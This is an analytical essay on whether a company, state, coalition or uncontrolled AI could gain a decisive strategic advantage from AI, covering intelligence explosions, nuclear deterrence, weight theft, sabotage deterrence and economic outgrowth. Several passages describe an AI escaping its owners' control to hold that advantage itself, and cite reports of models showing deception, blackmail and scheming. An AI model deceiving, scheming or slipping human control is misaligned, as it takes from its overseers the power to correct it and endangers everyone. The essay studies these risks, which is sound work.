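# Who gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI first, and how that changes the outcome

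## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and who might hold one

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what might follow the invention of machines far more intelligent than people. The idea has since entered policy discussions, often under other names. Mateusz, who wrote an analysis of the AI race with the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Americans who want to race China to advanced AI rarely use Bostrom's phrase. They speak of "robust military superiority" or "decisive economic and military advantage", and mean much the same thing. If AI can confer such an advantage, it could go to a company, a government, an alliance, or an AI system that no one controls, and a great deal depends on which of them gets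 it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, defines it more loosely as AI that can automate most of the tasks people now perform. AI that met only the looser definition would still matter strategically, because those tasks include weapons engineering, intelligence analysis and AI research.

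Superintelligence is a more advanced stage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Some experts use a stricter definition, a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters for conquest, because a machine that could outwit any one person would still face several billion people, with their armies and institutions.

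An intelligence explosion might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI systems do most AI research, the number and speed of human researchers no longer limit progress. Each generation of systems builds a better one, which does the next round of research faster. Limits on computing power and energy could still slow progress, though AI might also speed up chip design. Amadori and colleagues report that many people conclude that a developer who crosses this threshold with even a small lead would see the lead grow, because better AI is better at AI research. This is a conjecture, and Mateusz points out that nobody knows what conditions would set off the process or where it would stop. It is also uncertain whether the resulting lead would be enough to overpower a nuclear-armed state.

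### From advantage to singleton

By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns capacity, so an agent could have the advantage without using it.

If the agent does use its decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom expects the result to be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. An agency with a decisive lead is already close to this position, because it can use its technology to stop potential rivals from catching up, especially in the fields on which its security depends.

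The definition of a singleton doesn't specify a form of government. A democratic world republic would be a singleton if no army or breakaway region could overturn it. So would a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. All three could solve problems that a world of separate powers cannot, such as arms races. A singleton can contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise goes almost unnoticed in daily life. A singleton could also arise without conquest, from a moral code whose followers favour one another until everybody finds it worthwhile to join.

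A bad singleton is dangerous because no independent power exists outside it. When a single state goes bad today, competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, and the example of better-run countries encourages reformers at home. Bostrom observes that none of these correctives would operate in a bad singleton, and that good surveillance and security technology might make it permanently stable. This is the main reason to care more about who holds a decisive strategic advantage than about who becomes an ordinary great power.

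### Weaker kinds of lead

People often use the language of decisive advantage for things that fall well short of it. A first-mover advantage is the benefit of arriving early, such as customers, experience, and the chance to set standards. It can be large and still fade as others copy. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, however, uses "first-mover advantage" for a wonder weapon that could overwhelm any enemy system, which is close to what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage. The size of the lead and the time others need to close it would make such a weapon decisive, rather than the fact of arriving first.

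Military superiority is harder to distinguish from a decisive strategic advantage. A state can have the best forces in the world and still be unable to dictate to a rival that can answer with nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the balance of power can survive a country falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but would not survive it falling behind in superintelligence. For the advantage to be decisive, the leader would have to be able to neutralise an opponent's defences, including its retaliatory forces, while suffering little harm itself. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, and that the requirements change over time, since a technology that could have conquered the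 world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

As evidence, Mateusz cites the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political results it wanted. Mateusz also cites the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. I think the wars are the better evidence.

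Any industrial state could subdue North Sentinel, but these states lack a motive and the willingness to kill the inhabitants. Mateusz makes that willingness part of the test by requiring dominance at "acceptable moral costs", a condition absent from Bostrom's definition. A holder without scruples could therefore dominate with a smaller lead than a holder with them.

A commercial monopoly is weaker still. A company that sold every AI system in the world might still depend on governments that tax it, enforce its contracts and can break it up. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online reading group on Bostrom's book (KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7*, 2014) that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing everyone else's. Economic dominance by a state is different, and researchers at RAND, an American policy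 institute, call it "decisive economic advantage".

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

From the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. If any country in modern times has had a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, it was most likely the United States in those years.

The stockpile was small for most of that time. US Department of Energy figures released in 1993 put it at 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, which concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to beat the Soviet Union. The war plan that the chiefs approved that December began with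 the loss of most of Western Europe. The Allies would then bomb from Britain, hold North Africa and fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944 and 1945. Soviet planners also seem to have pictured the war going this way.

According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gian Gentile, 2000), the committee also found that the bombing would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unify the population and strengthen its will to fight.

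Some readers of Bostrom think the United States did have a decisive strategic advantage. One member of the 2014 reading group suggested that it could have struck with its first few bombs, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. A commenter on the forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* claimed only that the United States could probably have stopped the Soviets from getting the bomb, and asked to hear from somebody who knew the history better. This narrower claim is more plausible, but complete world domination would also have required the United States to occupy the Soviet Union or keep it disarmed indefinitely. Its army was shrinking from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine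 months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Judging by the planners' own evidence, the nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

The monopoly did not even gain the United States much in negotiations. Stalin feared that Washington would use the bomb to extract concessions and responded with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness", starting at the London foreign ministers' meeting of September 1945. Holloway judges that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, might have led to something like a singleton by consent, at least in that field, but it failed. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called it a design for "a veiled monopoly for the United States", according to American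 Scientist.

That left the option of attacking before the monopoly ended. Gentile shows that preventive war had serious support inside the government, though its supporters were often cryptic about it. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll advised that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider such a change of strategy. They sent the report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and a covering letter acknowledging that the decision was political. Civilians also argued for preventive war. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Kenneth Blackwell's review of the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, lists the advocates Quester discusses, including Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand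 Russell. Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and would have carried out the threat, to make a later war between two nuclear powers impossible.

Preventive war never became US policy. Two of its most prominent official advocates, General Orvil Anderson and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, called for it publicly only in 1950, after the US had lost its nuclear monopoly. Anderson was removed as commander of the Air War College for his remarks.

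Historians explain the restraint in different ways. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Alex Wellerstein (2025) gives more weight to President Harry Truman himself. In July 1948, with Berlin under Soviet blockade, the defense secretary asked Truman to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. The service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs all supported the request. Truman refused, telling them that "this isn't a military weapon". This account comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Lilienthal was a party to the dispute, but he wrote the entry that same evening, so it is not open to Gentile's complaint that Truman's memoirs read a later doctrine of deterrence back into the 1940s. Truman's reluctance also had limits, and that September he assured military leaders that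 he would order the bomb's use if it became necessary. A speaker in the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* goes further, arguing that Truman treated the Hiroshima bomb as a military weapon and meant to use the monopoly for as long as it lasted.

The United States held back partly because its leaders did not want such a war and partly because its planners doubted that bombing would win it. Because both reasons applied, the case is poor evidence of what a government would do if victory were easy and certain. It is better evidence that a government with an advantage still has to decide whether to use it, and that the decision can depend on who makes it. Truman overruled every service chief on custody of the bomb, which a different president might not have done.

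Bostrom doubts that an AI system would hesitate in the same way. *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine account of the argument in Dialogue Review, gives the example that most people will not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An artificial agent need not share that caution, or the moral aversion that Quester attributes to democracies.

### Five possible holders

Those who build a technology may not hold the advantage it brings. KatjaGrace remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world with nuclear weapons, a small group within the project would have found it hard to do so. The physicists at Los Alamos, for example, had no bombers to deliver the weapons. AI might weaken that constraint, because a sufficiently capable system could supply much of the labour and expertise that a small group now needs from other people.

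This makes a company, or the few people who lead it, the first candidate. The second is a democratic government, which could build the AI itself or take control of a company's. The third is an authoritarian government, which could do either with less constraint from courts and elections. The fourth is a coalition of states. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead and share the benefits with countries that support it. The last is an AI system outside human control, which could start out belonging to any of the other four. Amadori and colleagues find that experts who expect superintelligence soon disagree about this last possibility. Some assume that its operators will be able to control it, while others expect them to lose control, which would leave the AI itself with the advantage.

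The candidates differ in who would hold power, meaning how many people would still have to consent to a decision that binds everyone. They also differ in who would control information, including what the rest of the world could find out and say about the holder, and in whose values would last. American restraint over the bomb could change with an election. On February 11, 1953, three weeks after taking office, President Dwight Eisenhower told the National Security Council that it should consider using tactical atomic weapons in Korea. In a singleton that is secure against every threat, such a change would happen only if the holder allowed it.

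## How large an AI lead would have to be to dominate rivals by force

The argument that AI could let someone dominate the world by force rests on four premises:

1. A small lead widens once AI does the work of AI research.
2. The wider lead yields military means that overcome nuclear deterrence.
3. Rivals fail to copy the leader's AI, sabotage it or attack in time.
4. The leader keeps control of its own AI.

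A government or company gains a decisive strategic advantage only if all four premises hold. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 24 percent. But they aren't independent, because a very fast intelligence explosion would make the first three more likely and the last one less likely. If only the last one fails, the AI itself holds the decisive strategic advantage.

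### How a small lead could widen

Bostrom starts from a simple relation. The speed at which an AI system improves is the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort ("optimization power") and R is the difficulty ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply most of the effort. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than everyone else working on it. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next, and growth is exponential if the difficulty stays constant.

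If two projects follow the same exponential curve six months apart, the leader's relative advantage in capability depends on how fast the curve rises. The leader is about 26 percent more capable than the follower if capability doubles every 18 months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The lead is worth even more if growth speeds up along the way. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival starts six months later. Although their takeoffs overlap, the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first gets over the top and starts down the other side.

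A six-month lead in AI is realistic. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop, including the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the slower country succeeded between one month and five years after the faster one. With a lead in that range, an AI project could finish a takeoff lasting a few days before its rival started one, but not a takeoff lasting decades.

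Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

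### Lead times speed

These claims depend on multiplying a project's lead by how much research has sped up. If research runs ten times faster than it used to, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old pace.

| Lead in calendar time | Ordinary progress it equals at 10 times the speed | At 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
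| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

A tenfold speed-up is not an extreme assumption in this debate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeds up its research. He thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its successors without human help.

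A six-month lead with research running at ten times the normal speed equals five years of ordinary progress. That is only slightly more than the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, which did not bring world domination. To get a lead of 20 years, the low end of Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, a project would need to be two calendar years ahead at ten times the normal speed, or six months ahead at 40 times. So a lead of months is decisive only if research speeds up much more than tenfold, or if an early weapon makes the comparison with 1991 irrelevant.

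Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He took "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since that revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of its competitors could plausibly have conquered them. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that length are reasonably common.

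No country managed this during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's explanation was that spies had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. An AI company would have to keep its secrets within one organisation, for a few years at most. Research would speed up enormously, but leaks and spying would still depend largely on people and happen at close to human speed.

Kokotajlo later decided that the core of this argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the best case for the leader, because it assumes that each project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90 percent of the leader's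 new ideas come from public research, which both projects can use, its lead in ideas grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

If tools that anyone can buy make everyone's research ten times faster at once, a company that was six months ahead is now only about 18 days ahead. The multiplication in the table works only if the leader speeds up first and the rival waits six months for the same boost. How much of the acceleration stays inside the leading project therefore matters more than how fast research speeds up worldwide. Kokotajlo still guessed that one corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

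Christiano doubts that a small group could keep such a large lead. In the reading group run by KatjaGrace, he argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Another member replied that the team would only have to beat the world's armies, not its whole economy, and Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than those armies. But by the reckoning behind the 10,000-fold estimate, a project spending 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold gain, and a state could spend far more. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agrees that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

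*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that an AI able to overwhelm today's armies may be unable to overwhelm a rival whose own AI is one step behind. On a numbered scale of capability, a project at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. According to the paper, people who expect a decisive strategic advantage tend instead to picture a level of AI that defeats anyone who lacks it. The paper adds that catching up may be easier than leading, since each advance at the frontier requires more computing power than the last and a follower can learn from the leader's models.

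Bostrom could accept most of this. In his example, the rival is six months behind the leader and many levels behind in capability. The disagreement is about how many levels the leader gains in six months, which depends on whether better algorithms keep making it easier to find better ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a key uncertainty. Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI research programme for long enough to settle it.

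### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but the United States, China and Russia all have them now. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. It might come from better drones, or from cyberweapons that could cripple a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly", the only one of the two that fits Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy.

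Deterrence between nuclear powers rests on mutual assured destruction, the expectation that either country could devastate the other even after being struck first. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, breaks this into conditions that an attacker might try to undermine. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about.

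Aschenbrenner is confident that superintelligence could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of small drones to disable weapons on the ground, and automated factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thinks the leader could destroy a rival's forces without significant casualties of its own.

Amodei makes a weaker claim, that he is "not totally sure" nuclear deterrence would hold against what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He mentions threats to submarines, to the people who operate nuclear weapons and to the satellites that detect launches, but grants that all of these threats may prove infeasible. He also suggests that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any moment at which a nuclear response would seem appropriate, and better weapons on the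 defending side would not address that possibility.

A long tradition in nuclear strategy holds that a very small surviving force is enough to deter. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in *To Cap the Volcano* (1969) that real political leaders would see it as a catastrophic blunder to bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities. By that standard, a country able to destroy nearly all of an enemy's arsenal would still be deterred by the weapons that survived.

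To show what superior missile defence can do, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. That is a very good result against conventional warheads, but if the three missiles that got through were nuclear, they could destroy three cities. The United States tried to build a shield against Soviet missiles in the 1980s through the Strategic Defense Initiative, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impermeable defence proved unfeasible despite heavy investment.

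The attacker would also have to know in advance that the plan would work. It could run simulations, but it couldn't rehearse against the real arsenal, and pimpale reports the objection that a new weapon may fail in its first use in the field. The defender could also respond by building more launchers, moving them more often or keeping them at higher readiness, and some of these measures are cheap compared with finding every weapon.

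Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a lead in AI is rather unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons as well as good designs, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Aschenbrenner argues that AI would solve robotics too and bring about an industrial explosion. He may be right, but the leader would still have to keep its lead until the factories were built. Hacking would need much less construction, which is why accounts of a quick victory so often include it.

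An AI lead could be large enough to cause a nuclear war but too small to win one if AI made nuclear arsenals look vulnerable without making them so. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn pointed out in a 2018 RAND study that even the impression of vulnerability could be destabilising. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect nuclear powers whose arsenals seem vulnerable to move towards hair-trigger alert and to treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack.

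Subnuclear dominance seems plausible for a state with the equivalent of a two- or three-decade lead. The case for a strategic monopoly is much weaker, because several technologies that do not yet exist would all have to work almost perfectly the first time, against an opponent with strong reasons to prepare. Amodei argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. This is reasonable as a precaution, but the argument does not include an estimate of how likely deterrence is to fail.

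### Copying and theft

The leader has to stay ahead long enough to build and use its weapons, and rivals can shorten its lead by stealing. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who copies it and has enough chips and skilled staff can run the model without paying for the research or the training.

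Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take far longer than a few months. Rivals can also close part of the gap without breaking in, by distillation, or training their own model on the answers the leader's model gives to ordinary customers.

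Theft of weights complicates Kokotajlo's point about human speed. Spies who smuggle out blueprints one at a time fall further behind as research accelerates, but copying the weights once gives them everything the model can do, including AI research. Aschenbrenner particularly fears that China could use a stolen automated researcher to start its own intelligence explosion, and that it might finish first if it took fewer precautions than the United States.

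Speed still gives the leader some protection. If progress runs at ten times the old pace, weights stolen three months ago are as outdated as weights two and a half years old would have been before. The thief is three months behind, plus any time it loses by having fewer chips. That is closer than before, but on Bostrom's timetable, a rival three months behind would only be reaching the crossover when the leader reached strong superintelligence.

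Bostrom gives two further reasons why copying might get harder as the gap widens. A follower too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, because the leader has moved to a more advanced technology. And a project staffed mainly by AI would have fewer disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or poach. AI may also help companies defend their networks, but it will help attackers too, and nobody knows which side will gain more. A leader could not count on keeping its lead with today's security, but might be able to if it locked down its weights before the intelligence explosion began.

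### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival that can't steal the leader's AI may still be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modeled on mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence may use the system to dominate others, or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished. If every government understands this, none will try for a strategic monopoly, because each would expect to lose its investment.

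The threatened state could begin with espionage and covert interference in a rival's training runs. If these failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the early steps would usually be enough. A leader could bury its data centres, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. The buried data centres would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders, and rivals could attack them during construction.

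*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers, although it needs upkeep. Governments would have to make clear what they would attack and how far they would go, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. The paper also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a project follows the rules. In the paper's account, the standoff is meant to buy time for such agreements and is unlikely to last for decades.

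Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the scheme seriously but see several weaknesses. One is that sabotage can stop a training run but not the spread of better algorithms and chips. As these improve, developers will need less hardware to reach a given level of AI, and at some point they may not need a large, visible data centre. Rivals would then have no obvious target to threaten, so deterrence can at best slow AI development.

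The scheme could also become more violent over time. It is safest while cyberattacks work, since they can do damage without killing anyone. But a state-backed project could use its own AI to find and fix software flaws and to watch for insiders. Even now, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks, including in wartime. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system there.

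Deterrence also requires both sides to see the situation in the same way. The leader must believe that rivals see superintelligence as a mortal threat and would attack to prevent it. Unlike the atomic bomb, whose effects Soviet and American leaders had seen, superintelligence has never been demonstrated, and some officials doubt that it is coming. A rival that didn't believe in a strategic monopoly would have little reason to risk a war to prevent one, so a leader might gain one unopposed because its rivals were sceptical. Bostrom warned in 2014 that intelligence agencies might miss the approach of an intelligence explosion. They have had less excuse since an official American commission publicly recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024.

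The scheme has only modest historical support. Governments have been more willing to discuss preventive attacks on major powers than to carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as a model for covert sabotage, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

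Even if these criticisms are right and the threat of sabotage doesn't create stable deterrence, one well-timed act of sabotage could still stop a project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The leader can't be sure that a frightened rival will show the restraint that the United States showed in the 1960s. The leader's best chance is an intelligence explosion so fast or so secret that nobody reacts before it is over.

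### Keeping control of the AI

Speed and secrecy create another problem for the leader, which also has to control the AI it builds. An AI that could defeat every other army in the world could presumably defeat its owner's army too. The owner has an advantage only as long as the AI follows orders. If it stops, the AI has the advantage over its owner as well as everyone else.

People can also lose control without a revolt. The commentator thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people nominally in charge have lost control if they can't exercise it in practice. For example, a general might approve every plan because the AI's plans are too complicated to check.

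Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start a full-throttle intelligence explosion with today's safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They point out that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages, so engineers couldn't use their usual method of trying something, watching it fail and fixing it. Amodei doesn't accept that theory shows disaster to be inevitable, or even probable, because he thinks such predictions rest on hidden assumptions about how AI systems form goals. He still considers the risk real, and reports that AI models have shown deception, blackmail and scheming.

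Rivals can catch up while the leader works on controlling its AI. Aschenbrenner says the leader might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. That pause would use up the whole of a six-month lead. A project two years ahead could pause and stay in front, but one two months ahead would have to choose between letting its rival overtake it and continuing with an AI it had not finished checking.

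## Whether an AI lead could become lasting economic dominance

A country might also dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing until its output dwarfs the rest of the world's. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader. If he is right, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without breaking any international norm.

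### Why a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and at equal growth rates that ratio will be the same in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to change this once it can do physical as well as mental work. Today a country can't quickly turn wealth into more workers, but with AGI it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. A similar feedback loop may have accelerated growth until about 1880. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people began to have fewer children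 as they got richer, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI systems could restart the loop by taking the place of the additional people.

To show what accelerating growth does to relative sizes, Davidson uses a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With k at 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the gap develops like this:

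| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 to 1 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe the period before shortages of energy, materials or new ideas slow growth.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one 50 years later, and the gap in size grows while the gap in time stays the same, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. In another of Davidson's examples, with more familiar numbers, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of its rival's.

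### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the competition is between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output for lasting dominance. It could then stop trading and still outgrow everyone else, or agree only to trades that preserved its lead.

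Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. If its output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would rise to about 70 percent. The same growth would raise China's share from about 20 percent to two thirds. These figures show what a rise as large as Britain's would mean, but they are weak evidence that one will happen. Britain's rise took four centuries and the help of an empire, and it still ended with only 8 percent of world output.

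An alliance might not need any such rise. Davidson's rough shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, though the bloc would fall below half if Australia left.

The second objection Davidson considers is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. He imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

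The assumption that everyone loses equally favors the leader. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its production while the rest of the world lost one third, the country's share would fall to 43 percent, and the others could outgrow it.

### Why diffusion is the hardest objection

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the 20th century by adopting existing technologies. Copying can be quick in AI too. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

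Ordinary business would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI is most valuable when combined with them. An American AI system might teach workers in Germany to make advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit, although a single company could charge monopoly prices.

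Each of these sales would make an American company richer but reduce America's share of future world output. To outgrow the world, the US government would have to block them, at the risk of losing the customers to Chinese AI companies. It would also have to shut other democracies out of trade, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do it anyway. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a bloc of its own if it were ahead in AI.

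Kokotajlo argues that people copy at human speed, but that helps the leader only if its followers lack good AI of their own. A German company with access to a nearly equal model could take apart an American robot and work out, at close to machine speed, how to make it. The leader would therefore have to restrict access to its AI as well as guard its designs, but AI companies make money by selling that access.

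The fourth objection Davidson considers is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent that some members could use against the rest. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer never to start. Davidson replies that some groups would take the risk, as coup plotters do, or might use AI to make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on two other replies, that a common ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The reply about governments is stronger, because an alliance with barely half of world output would have no authority above its members, and their ideologies could change.

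Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He doesn't know how hard that would be, or whether any government would try.

### Whether one company could do it

To become economically dominant, a company would have to grow much faster than a country would. In Davidson's scenario, one company automates AI research before its competitors and extends its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging other projects. For months or years it controls nearly all the useful mental labour in the world. It still needs factories, machines and robots to turn that labour into goods, and must have more of them than everybody else combined before a competitor catches up.

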